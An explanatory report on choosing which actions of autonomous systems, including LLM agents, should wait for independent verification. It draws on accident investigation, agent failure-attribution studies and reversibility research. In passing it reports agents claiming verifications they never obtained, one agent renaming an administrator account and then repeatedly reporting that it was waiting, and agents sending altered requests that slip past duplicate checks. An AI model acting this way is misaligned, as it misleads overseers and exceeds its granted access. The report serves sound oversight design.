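# Deciding which actions of autonomous systems require independent verification before execution

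## How investigators find the event that decided an accident

An autonomous system, such as a software agent, a robot or a driverless car, acts without a person directing each step. Independent verification is a check on a proposed action by a person or mechanism that does not share the system's information, reasoning or faults. Only some actions can wait for such a check, and choosing them requires knowing which actions decide outcomes. Accident investigators have long studied that question, though only after the damage is done. The systematic collection of events that decide outcomes goes back to the American psychologist John Flanagan, who in his 1954 article on the critical incident technique asked researchers to gather direct observations of behaviour that had plainly helped or harmed the result of a task. His technique depends on comparing many incidents. An investigator with only one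 accident to study needs other tools, because there is a single outcome and many events came before it.

### One accident, four methods

The US Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard for the department's sites and contractors, describes several of these tools. Two of its worked examples concern the same accident, in which a worker acting as pipefitter was jackhammering indoors, where a sump (a pit that collects liquid) was planned, and hit a 13.2-kilovolt electrical cable.

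Investigators usually work from an events and causal factors chart, a timeline that they start as soon as they learn of the accident and redraw as evidence comes in. Rectangles show events in order from left to right, and ovals above them show conditions, which are circumstances that influenced the events. A diamond marks the accident, and a dashed outline marks anything the investigators assume without validated evidence. The first version is incomplete, and the investigators use its gaps to decide which evidence to collect next.

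The standard gives no dates for the cable strike, so the order of the early boxes is a reconstruction. At some point the site changed its electrical distribution system without updating the engineering drawings. An Environmental Group, which normally supports and oversees projects, took over the design of this one and removed the environment, safety and health review from the task. The design put the sump above the cable. The group approved the work package without a preliminary hazard analysis. The crew did not get an indoor excavation permit, and the worker then started the jackhammer without suitable protective equipment. Several ovals belong above these boxes: the drawings in use were preliminary, the site had no way to report field changes to the people who kept the drawings, and the pipefitters and their planner did not know the rules on indoor excavation.

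In barrier analysis, investigators then identify the barriers between the hazard (the cable) and the target (the pipefitter). For each barrier, they record how it performed, why it failed and how the failure affected the accident. There were three barriers in the cable strike. Engineering drawings could have shown the cable, but the project never procured the as-built set that locates utility lines. An excavation permit would have given somebody a chance to find the cable, but nobody applied for one. Protective equipment could have kept the shock from the worker, but the site required no hazard controls for jackhammering. Investigators using this method assume that an accident requires at least one missing or failed barrier, and often involves several, because sites use multiple barriers so that one can compensate if another fails.

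The permit is relevant to designers of autonomous systems because it is a checkpoint, which holds a proposed action until it passes a check. This checkpoint failed because the people doing the work did not know that the dig required a permit, not because an inspector wrongly approved it.

Barrier analysis covers only the barriers that somebody intended to be there. Change analysis covers some of what it misses. Investigators compare the accident with a similar situation that ended well, or with the work as designed, and list the differences under what, when, where, who and how. For the cable strike, the "who" entry is arguably the most informative. A support organization had taken on a function that belongs to line management, and the job went ahead without the design review, the facilities group's approval of the construction package or the hazard analysis. These three omissions look separate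 in a list of failed barriers, but they may share one cause. The Department of Energy warns that change analysis has limited value where analysts overlook subtle changes, and recommends adding its results to the chart.

That leaves the counterfactual test: would the accident have happened without this event? If not, the event was necessary, and the standard describes the chart as a picture of the conditions and events "necessary and sufficient" for the accident. Investigators apply the same test to missed discoveries with a related tool, the missed opportunity matrix. They list each point at which somebody could have noticed a problem and estimate how likely noticing it would have been to change the outcome. For the cable strike, the test gives the following answers, all of which are judgements.

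| Change to the history | Would the jackhammer still have hit the cable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The site updates its drawings after the electrical changes | Perhaps | The crew worked from preliminary drawings and might never have seen the correct ones |
| The safety review stays in the project | Probably not | A hazard analysis would have given reviewers a reason to look for utility lines |
| The designers put the sump elsewhere | No | Nobody digs above the cable |
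| The crew obtains an excavation permit | Probably not | The permit process invites a search for the cable, though a search based on the outdated drawings could miss it |
| The worker wears suitable protective equipment | Yes | The strike still happens, but the shock may do less harm |

The test returns a set of events, so anyone who wants a single decisive event needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the latest, the earliest or the one with the largest effect. In the cable strike, the latest event is the crew working without a permit, and the earliest is the failure to update the drawings, which may have happened long before the crew arrived. A site would put its next check in quite different places depending on which of these it treated as decisive.

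### The American crash survey and its 94 per cent

A well-known figure in American road safety is as large as it is because of such a rule. Between 2005 and 2007, at the request of Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent researchers to crash scenes around the country. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), they monitored ambulance and police radio so they could arrive before the vehicles had gone, interviewed drivers and witnesses on the spot, and collected data on at least 600 items. They included only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that an ambulance was sent to and that left at least one light passenger vehicle needing a tow.

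The researchers then coded each crash as a simplified linear chain, following a scheme that K. Perchonok of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had proposed in 1972. The critical pre-crash event is the event that made the crash imminent, such as a vehicle running off the edge of the road or turning across an intersection. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event, and is often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned each crash one critical reason, which they attributed to a driver, a vehicle, the road or the atmospheric conditions. Associated factors are other circumstances likely to increase the probability of a crash, such as rain, worn tyres or fatigue. The researchers recorded every factor that applied, without judging whether it had contributed to the crash.

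One of NHTSA's examples shows how researchers code a crash with several contributing factors. The driver of a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain on a curved, uphill stretch of highway. She lost control, and the truck rotated, struck a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. Its two rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left (less than a millimetre). The researchers coded the critical event as a loss of control from travelling too fast for the conditions, and the critical reason as a driver decision error. They coded the tyres as an associated factor, along with the wet road, even though the agency presents the case as an illustration of vehicle deficiency. In another example, a driver went through an intersection without seeing a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered, and the researchers coded the sign, rather than the driver, as the critical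 reason.

The survey's best-known result comes from NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which uses a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. Researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes (±2.2 points). Vehicles and the environment each accounted for about 2 per cent, and the reason was unknown in the remaining 2 per cent. Among the driver-related reasons, 41 per cent were recognition errors, such as inattention or a failure to look, and 33 per cent were decision errors, such as driving too fast for a curve.

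People soon read the figure as a statement about blame. The headline of the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) put the driver "at fault" in 94 per cent of crashes, although the column below it defined a critical reason correctly. A Maine resident sent the fact sheet to the state legislature with a note that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent, and used it to argue that no data show that vehicle inspections make roads safer. NHTSA had said in the fact sheet that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. It had also explained that its researchers looked at vehicles only from the outside, so they had some chance of recording a worn tyre but very little chance of recording a hidden defect. NHTSA's survey is therefore a particularly poor basis for an argument about inspections.

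Comparing associated factors with critical reasons gives a rough idea of how much the coding rule leaves out. According to NHTSA, researchers found a tyre or wheel deficiency on an estimated 192,000 vehicles, but coded tyres or wheels as the critical reason in about 19,000 crashes. They noted a wet, slick or otherwise adverse road surface for about 473,000 vehicles, and coded slick roads as the critical reason in about 26,000 crashes. The figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because the first counts vehicles and the second counts crashes, and a factor's presence does not prove that it mattered. Still, the gap for tyres is tenfold, so there could be many crashes like the pickup's, in which bald tyres and a fast driver may both have been necessary.

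The 94 per cent also has a structural cause. A driver is nearly always the last party able to act before a crash, so investigators who look for the last failure will tend to pick the driver. In any automated system where a person has to approve each action, they would tend to pick the human supervisor, regardless of how the action came to be proposed.

### Objections, and what can be said in reply

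All of these methods start from a known bad outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it. An investigator who knows about the cable sees the missing permit as a glaring omission, but a planner who had never heard of indoor excavation permits would not have noticed that morning that one was missing. Hindsight also makes investigators overrate conditions that are just as common in jobs that end well. If half of all crews at a site dig without a permit and hardly any of them hit a cable, the missing permit is still part of the explanation, but it does little to help identify which digs need stopping.

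Change analysis offers a partial answer because it requires a comparison, but the result is only as good as the baseline. The Department of Energy lets analysts compare the accident with an earlier uneventful job or with an ideal one. Nearly every real job departs from the ideal, and most of the departures are harmless. About 18 per cent of the drivers in the crash survey were doing something other than driving, mostly talking to passengers or on the phone, but the survey has no baseline of uneventful trips, so this figure doesn't measure how dangerous talking is. The researchers did guard against another kind of hindsight. They hurried to the scene partly because people who leave it are likely to rethink what happened and change their account.

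Another complaint is that one investigator chooses one cause. NHTSA concedes that assigning a single critical reason "can be subjective". In *Crash Trifecta*, Dunn, Hickman and Hanowski tested whether a single reason can describe real events. They merged seven data sets from cars and trucks fitted with cameras and sensors during ordinary driving, and took from them 4,471 events: 138 crashes, 1,202 near-crashes, 3,060 milder conflicts and 71 curb strikes. They coded each event for three elements: unsafe behaviour before the event, eyes off the road for more than one second of the last five, and an unexpected traffic event, such as a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. About 70 per cent of the crashes had at least two elements, and about a quarter had all three. Recording only one reason for these crashes would have left out the other elements. Dunn and colleagues accept that a single critical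 reason may be suitable for less severe events.

Their data are better evidence against a single cause than for these three elements. Their columns add up to at least two elements being present in about 79 per cent of the near-crashes, a larger share than in the crashes. All three were present in almost identical shares of the two groups (24.1 and 24.6 per cent). Counting the elements therefore does not distinguish crashes from near-crashes. The categories also overlap. The examples of unsafe behaviour include distracted driving, and a distracted driver will often have looked away from the road as well, so one lapse can count twice.

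NHTSA defends the critical reason by pointing to its purpose. The agency wanted data for designing and evaluating crash-avoidance technology, such as electronic stability control and lane-departure warnings. These devices act in the last moments before a crash, so the last failure in the chain is the right one to study for them, whatever lies behind it. This defence justifies using the last failure to determine what an intervention just before the event could have caught, and the same would hold for a check placed immediately before an autonomous system executes an action. It does not explain why the dangerous action came up in the first place. The survey provides only associated factors for that question, along with the agency's advice that proper statistical analysis of them can reveal possible causes.

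### The decisive step in a failed run of AI agents

Developers of AI agents face the same problem, but they have an advantage over crash investigators because they can repeat a run. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In a multi-agent system, several agents take turns working on a shared task, so when the final answer is wrong, developers have a log of dozens of steps to examine.

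Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the counterfactual test into a formal definition for such logs. Let τ be the whole run, as a sequence of states and actions, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run. Leave every step before t as it was, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions accordingly. This gives a modified run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

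Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

in other words, if the correction turns failure into success. The step at which it happened is the decisive step. Where several mistakes pass the test, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest. NHTSA's researchers, with their linear chain, looked for the last failure before the crash, so the two traditions apply opposite rules to the same kind of material.

Which step counts as decisive depends on how the definition adjusts the later actions. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3 and makes an unrelated arithmetic error at step 9. If correcting the date also makes every later step correct, the run succeeds and step 3 is decisive. *ReCast* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step. It may well make the same error again at step 9, in which case the run still fails and step 3 is no longer decisive. When neither error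 qualifies on its own, *DCFA* (2026) relaxes the definition and selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. The cable strike raises a similar difficulty, since a permit might not have helped a crew whose drawings left out the cable.

Zhang and colleagues then built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer questions from two public benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench, which mostly require looking up information and combining it. Three experts read the logs and judged which agent and which step had decided each failure, but nobody tested these judgments by running the counterfactual in the definition. The labelling took about 84 hours, or some 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and the three discussed the doubtful ones until they reached a consensus.

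The main experiment tested whether a language model could do the experts' work. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time until the model reported a mistake, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error until one step was left. The best score for naming the responsible agent was 53.5 per cent, with the whole log at once, well above the average of about 21 per cent expected from random guessing over the same kinds of system. The best score for naming the decisive step was 14.2 per cent, with one step at a time, only slightly above the average of about 12 per cent expected from guessing.

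On longer logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell to nearly zero under all three procedures. Counting any answer within five steps as correct raised the best result on the hand-crafted system to 43 per cent. That would give a developer some help in finding a bug, but little help to anyone who has to stop a particular action. Using two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently improve the results.

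It is uncertain how far these scores carry over to newer models, and the benchmarks themselves may account for part of the weakness. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures often have several plausible attributions, and that the design of existing benchmarks largely explains why language models appeared to struggle with the task. This is the single-cause objection applied to a new field. If three competent readers can each defend a different step, a model that picks a step other than the benchmark's answer has not necessarily misunderstood the run.

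One remedy is to run the counterfactual instead of imagining it. In counterfactual replay, a program changes a step of a failed run, lets the system continue from there and records whether it now succeeds. *AgenTracer* (2025) used replay to annotate failed runs automatically and introduced a small model, AgenTracer-8B, that traces failures from the log. In its published case study, a system gave the wrong answer "North". Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. Claude 4 Sonnet suggested that the problem at step 6 had deeper causes. AgenTracer-8B traced the failure to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, a mistake that only became apparent from evidence at step 11. The developers selected this case themselves, so it doesn't measure any model's accuracy, but it illustrates how a reviewer could repair step 6 and leave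 the wrong file in place.

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a replayed run that succeeds where the original failed may just have been luckier. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step under the same model and settings and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Rerunning from an early step also resamples every later step, so the early step can get credit for good luck that came afterwards. The method includes a rule to correct for this, and where several steps interact it uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It has been validated only on synthetic cases with known answers, so how well it identifies the decisive step in messy real runs is not yet known.

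Replay also requires restoring the earlier state of the world, which is possible for a benchmark question but not for a payment or an operation on a patient. When investigating such actions, investigators of AI systems are in much the same position as the researchers at the roadside.

### Where the error entered

Identifying the decisive step does not establish where the error began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the error's origin, which they define as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. They examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, 88 from Who&When and seven from a second public collection. They used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, as the annotator. A separate instance read each run from beginning to end and filled in a 38-field record, citing a specific step or log line for every field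 that names a step. The annotation did not use the human labels from Who&When, so the results could later be compared with them.

In the Who&When runs, errors entered early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and its symptom, meaning the wrong final answer or the end of the run, was 67 per cent of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42 per cent of the original errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 per cent, an agent asserted a fact or a verification that it had never obtained, or passed a made-up placeholder to a tool. In 11 per cent, an agent misread or dropped an observation.

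The origin was the same step that humans had labelled decisive in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When the origin came earlier, the median gap was 3 steps, and the decisive step usually acted on a wrong assumption already present in the plan or a list of facts. When it came later, the labelled step was in most cases a real error that the agents later repaired, while a different error remained until the end.

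The 37 earlier origins are somewhat hard to reconcile with the definition used in Who&When. Its experts had to label the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If a still earlier mistake led to the failure, correcting it should normally have saved the run too, so the experts should have labeled that one. In some runs, the earlier correction may not have been enough, and the annotator did record a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs. In others, the experts may have labeled the step where the wrong assumption did visible damage and missed the earlier step that wrote it into the plan. Only replay could distinguish these explanations, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems.

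In 68 runs (72 per cent), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure, as a search result, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence reached an agent but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on, as when a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response in the whole sample fully removed the error. Typically, the system changed its next action but kept working from the same mistaken belief.

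The logs often contained something for a reviewer to find, which is encouraging for the design of checks, but the hindsight objection applies in full because the annotator knew that every run had failed. The study also has no successful runs for comparison. A long log may often contain statements that conflict, so without a count from runs that ended well, the 72 per cent figure does not show how many correct actions a reviewer would also have stopped. The objection is weaker for 32 of the 68 runs, where the contrary evidence was already available when the error entered. Whether a check should sit where the error enters or at the point of execution depends on the drawbacks of each, which the study did not measure.

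The annotation also limits the findings. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between the model's annotations and those of people using the same protocol, and they expect that a human check would change some of the error-type labels. The model rated its own confidence as high for 38 records and medium for 55. It placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of the Who&When runs. That is reasonable agreement for two sets of labels based on different questions, but it does not establish that either set is right.

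A text search revealed a problem with the human labels in Who&When. In 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-crafted system, a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. In some of the accuracy scores for failure attribution, a model therefore gets credit for agreeing with a doubtful diagnosis. The experts who labeled the runs had examined the agents more closely than the software around them, a pattern that investigators of physical accidents would recognize.

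The sample has a more serious gap for choosing which actions to verify. In 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, because the tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed environments, so the worst possible outcome was a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues describe a contrasting run from another collection, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent's memory to an earlier state would not have undone either. Investigators reading the log of a failed task will find such actions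 only if they look for them, and they cannot find those that have not yet gone wrong. The search for critical steps (actions that trigger immediate, irreversible and intolerable harm if done wrongly) therefore has to start from the possible consequences.

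## How consequence analysis picks out the steps to check

Consequence analysis traces what follows from a wrong action, including how bad the result gets and whether anyone can undo it. It can start before any accident has happened. Its central concept, the critical step, comes from industrial safety. *Critical Steps*, by Muschara, Farris and Marinus, defines it as a human action that triggers immediate, irreversible and intolerable harm to people, products or property if someone performs it, or an action before it, improperly. The book was written for managers of hazardous work, but its examples include clicking on a link in an email and carrying a newborn baby down a flight of stairs. The three conditions don't depend on the actor being human, so designers can also apply them to autonomous systems.

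In *The Critical Steps in Workplace Safety*, an interview from Safety Labs by Slice, Muschara uses arithmetic to explain why a few steps should be singled out. Suppose that a worker performs each of 100 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that errors are independent. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An error somewhere is therefore more likely than not, so it is important to identify the steps where one must not occur. An agent that takes 1,000 actions and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time has almost the same chance of a flawless run, because the longer job offsets its better reliability.

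### Hard cases for the three conditions

Muschara's usual example is a skydiver stepping out of the aircraft. The skydiver cannot undo that step, and will die if the parachute fails and there is no reserve. He concedes that the harm is not strictly immediate, since the skydiver falls for some time first.

The concession matters more for slower harms. Suppose a system sets a repeat prescription too high, and the drug damages the patient's kidneys over six weeks. Read literally, the definition excludes this action. But a delay only helps if somebody uses it. If a blood test in the second week would reveal the problem while the kidneys can still recover, the prescription is not the last chance to prevent the harm. If nobody has scheduled a test, the patient is in much the same position as the skydiver. A more useful condition is therefore

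time to harm < time to detect the error + time to respond.

*The Hidden Power of Critical Steps* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a critical step as a single step that is unrecoverable if done wrong and could lead to disaster. This description does not mention immediacy.

"Irreversible" is harder to apply when repair is possible but very expensive. Suppose a system wipes a customer database that staff can rebuild from paper files in three months. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive, so the same deletion could be irreversible for a small firm but not for a large one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts such cases in a separate class, "hard to recover", for repairs that need a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. The separate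 class is more useful for choosing checks, because the designer then knows that a repair exists and can ask who would pay for it. Under either scheme, cost affects whether an action counts as reversible, so the second condition starts to overlap with the third.

Somebody has to set the threshold for "intolerable" harm, and an action that does no immediate harm can be the hardest to classify. Suppose a maintenance system switches off the only gas detector in a room. This causes no harm by itself, but an ordinary leak can then become an explosion. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) lists overriding or suppressing a safety function, such as inhibiting fire or gas detectors, among its examples of safety critical tasks, which seems right. For such actions, the designer should count the barriers that would remain afterwards. If none would, the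 action deserves the same attention as a critical step, even though harm would require a further event.

### The actions that come before

The words "or an action before it" cover packing the parachute. Jumping is the critical step, but even a perfect jump is fatal if the parachute was packed badly. Muschara calls the earlier actions that must go right "risk-important" actions.

One of his accident stories shows what they mean for a check. Two mechanics had to replace the packing, the seal around the stem of a valve, on a steam line that normally ran at 150 pounds per square inch. The site had isolated that section of pipe but not vented it. Steam was still blowing out around the stem when the mechanics arrived, so they worked on two other valves first. When they came back, the stem was dry, and they assumed the line had lost its pressure, but the old packing had expanded and sealed the leak.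 As they took off the last nut holding the packing in place, steam burst out and gave one of them second-degree burns on his hands, thighs and face.

Muschara identifies removing the last nut as the critical step and traces the error to the isolation plan, which omitted a vent valve. A check just before the last nut was removed would have been well placed, but a second mechanic looking at the same dry stem would probably have approved the work. The check needed to establish whether the line was under pressure, for instance by opening a vent. Checking a critical step therefore means checking both the action and the conditions that earlier actions were supposed to create.

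When a software agent reads a confidential file, nothing outside the agent changes, but its next outgoing message becomes more dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible once the agent has read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list.

### A procedure for selecting actions

A designer can combine the investigators' methods with these ideas into a procedure:

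1. Collect accidents and near misses. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) offers a test for what to include: an event is a precursor if slightly different behaviour or conditions would have turned it into a serious one.
2. Find the decisive step in each case.
3. Generalize that step to a class of actions.
4. Trace the consequences of a wrong action in that class, using an event tree, as far as the worst credible outcome.
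5. Mark the last point at which somebody can still prevent the harm.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the cable strike, "using a jackhammer" is too broad a class, because most jackhammering is uneventful, and "digging this sump" is too narrow, because nobody will dig it again. "Breaking ground without a current survey of buried lines" is about right. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of engineering slides, has a helpful format that describes a hazardous command by the controller that can give it, whether the controller gave it, the command itself and the context. Opening train doors is hazardous while the train is moving but routine when it is standing at a platform, so if the class named only the command, the doors would have to wait for a check at every station.

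An event tree starts from one wrong action and branches at each barrier that could stop the harm, usually into "works" and "fails". Three barriers give at most eight paths, each ending in an outcome. Analysts can attach a probability to every branch, but at this stage they only need the outcomes. Muschara advises looking at consequences regardless of probability, because people are very bad at estimating probabilities. Limiting the analysis to "credible" outcomes still requires some judgment of probability, since somebody has to decide which outcomes are too far-fetched to count. A reasonable rule is to exclude an outcome only if the team can write down what makes it impossible. An outcome that requires several barriers to fail together does not meet that test, because the same fault may disable them all.

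In the last step, the analyst works back along the worst path to the latest moment when an intervention would still change the outcome. If that moment comes before the system acts, the action needs a checkpoint. If it comes later and somebody will reliably be watching, the designer can choose whether to require one.

### Five actions in a hospital

A hypothetical system that manages medicines in a hospital takes five kinds of action. Action A records a delivery in the stock list. Action B orders drugs from a supplier. Action C writes a patient's weight into the medication record, which the system later uses to calculate doses. Action D moves a robotic arm inside a closed cabinet to draw a drug into a syringe. Action E starts the pump that delivers the drug into the patient's vein.

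Suppose the hospital's files contain one serious incident, in which a child received more than twice the intended dose because the system had copied a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms. Correcting the entry would have prevented the overdose, so the entry is the decisive step. The same class includes entries for any other measurement that determines a later dose, such as kidney function.

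The event tree for a wrong weight has three branch points. A dose limit in the software may block the calculated dose, a nurse may notice that the recorded weight is too high for the child, and somebody may stop the pump in time once it is running. If all three barriers fail, the child could die. The table gives the results for all five actions, assuming a fast-acting drug.

| Action | Worst credible outcome if it is wrong | What can put it right | Last point at which somebody can prevent the harm |
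|---|---|---|---|
| A: record a delivery | A drug runs out unexpectedly and treatment is late | Correcting the count | Before the shelf is empty |
| B: order drugs | The wrong drug arrives, and the hospital loses money and time | Cancelling or returning the order, perhaps for a fee | Before existing stock runs out |
| C: record a weight | A fatal overdose, through later actions | Correcting the record, until a dose based on it reaches the patient | Just before the pump starts |
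| D: fill a syringe | The wrong drug reaches the patient, through a later action | Discarding the syringe | Just before the pump starts |
| E: start the pump | Death | Nothing reliable | Just before the pump starts |

Only E is a critical step in the strict sense. C and D are preparatory, and a checkpoint before E could catch errors in either of them. However, it would have to test the recorded weight itself, for example by weighing the child again. A check that only compares the dose with the recorded weight will approve the overdose, because the dose is correct for that weight.

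The ratings for A and B depend on context. If a patient cannot go a day without a drug and no other hospital nearby stocks it, a wrong order could be fatal, and the last chance to prevent the harm may be when the order is sent. The single incident in the files would not have drawn attention to B, because the supplier plays no part in how a wrong weight leads to an overdose.

### Undoing, compensating and restoring

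The third column of the table groups remedies that work differently. Undoing an action means performing its inverse, which returns the world to how it was before. Compensating for an action means taking a further action that leaves the world different but acceptable, as when a hospital returns the wrong drugs and pays a fee. Restoring a saved state means overwriting the current state with a copy saved earlier.

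Zhai and colleagues use the first two to classify agents' actions. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does. This verbal definition is safer than their formula, which requires only that performing the action twice has the same effect as performing it once, and so would also fit deleting a file. Their other classes are reversible actions, such as setting a flag; compensable actions, such as booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee; and irreversible actions, such as a settled financial transaction. Waghmare and Sufi have five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible.

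The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it. Each classification is right for some emails. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo sending a medical record to a stranger. Designers who adopt either scheme should therefore classify messages by their content and recipient, not by the tool that sends them.

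Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The system must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Action C can fail all three, because the change log may omit the old weight, a clinician may have to sign any amendment, and a nurse may already have acted on the wrong figure. A log meets only the first requirement, although people often cite one as proof that an action is reversible.

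Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly, on small files and databases built for the purpose. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file, while a procedure that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, an agent created a database table and a later user added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the user's row. A developer who tests recovery by comparing the result with the starting state would record that loss as a success. The cases were chosen to expose problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails in practice.

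Reversibility labels are judgements. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 software tools for agents labels 333 as having no effect on the outside world, 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. The review suggests that designers should write those assumptions down next to the label, although it was not independent.

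In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long transaction split into steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM does this for language-model agents, generating the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. *POLAR* criticizes such systems because people can audit the rollback only after it has run. For an action with serious consequences, a reviewer would want to see the recovery plan first.

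### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many agent frameworks save the agent's state at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Software engineers call this saved copy a checkpoint, but in this report a checkpoint is a point at which an action waits for a check. The copy may cover the agent's conversation and plan, the files it is working on, or the memory of the whole machine it runs on. Restoring it does not undo the agent's effects on outside parties such as a supplier, a bank or a patient.

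Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, give a model of what happens on recovery. Let S be the agent's internal state and W the state of the outside world. The agent saves its state at time c and goes back to it at a later time r. Even if the save was complete, it resumes in

(S at time c, W at time r),

a combination that may never have existed before. If the hospital system saved its state, ordered a drug and then crashed, it resumes with no memory of an order that the supplier is already packing. It may well order again.

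Saving more often does not remove the gap between performing an action and recording it. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows, each with a lasting outside effect: 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps, then let it recover. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first and acted afterwards, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had marked as done. They placed every interruption at the worst possible moment, so these figures measure what happens after an interruption in the gap, not how often one occurs there. In their larger study of 1,735 runs on standard benchmarks, they found a lost record of an outside effect in only 40, mainly because few of the tasks used outside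 services. The failed runs in Who&When had the same limitation.

A common remedy is for the outside service to recognize a repeated request by an identifier and ignore it. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that this can fail with language models, because after a restore an agent tends to produce a somewhat different request that can get past the duplicate check. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that people who later find a bad record know what they have to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers expose any rollback mechanism.

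Zhai and colleagues conclude from their analysis that better planning cannot reduce the harm from an irreversible action that has already happened, but different tools can. Developers can add a cancellation function to a service, make actions reversible by default, or put irreversible steps later in the workflow. In the hospital, B is easier to put right if the supplier accepts free cancellations for an hour. E has no comparable remedy, but the system can finish its calculations and fill the syringe before it asks to start the pump, so that a reviewer sees everything that led up to the request. Where a designer can easily make an action reversible, that is usually better than adding a check.

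### Systems with no accidents to study

The selection procedure starts from accidents, which is a weakness because a new system has had none, and the accidents of the system it replaces may be a poor guide. For example, studying the mistakes of office clerks would not have helped anyone predict the agent that renamed its account after the colleague it was supposed to ask. Near misses help only once the system is running, and by then it may already have done serious harm. This weakness applies to the first two steps of the procedure, but the remaining steps need only a class of actions to examine, which can be obtained in other ways.

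The energy industry uses safety critical task analysis. The Energy Institute defines a safety critical task as one where human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, or fail to reduce its effects. In the first four of the eight steps, analysts identify the site's main hazards, identify and rank the tasks connected with them, learn how people actually do those tasks, and break each task into smaller actions. They then look for possible human failures and the circumstances that make them more likely, choose safety measures, implement and monitor those measures, and review how well the process worked. Examples of safety critical tasks include loading liquefied gas into a road tanker, testing a firewater pump and launching a lifeboat. A list of actions that start accidents would omit the last two, but errors in them make accidents worse.

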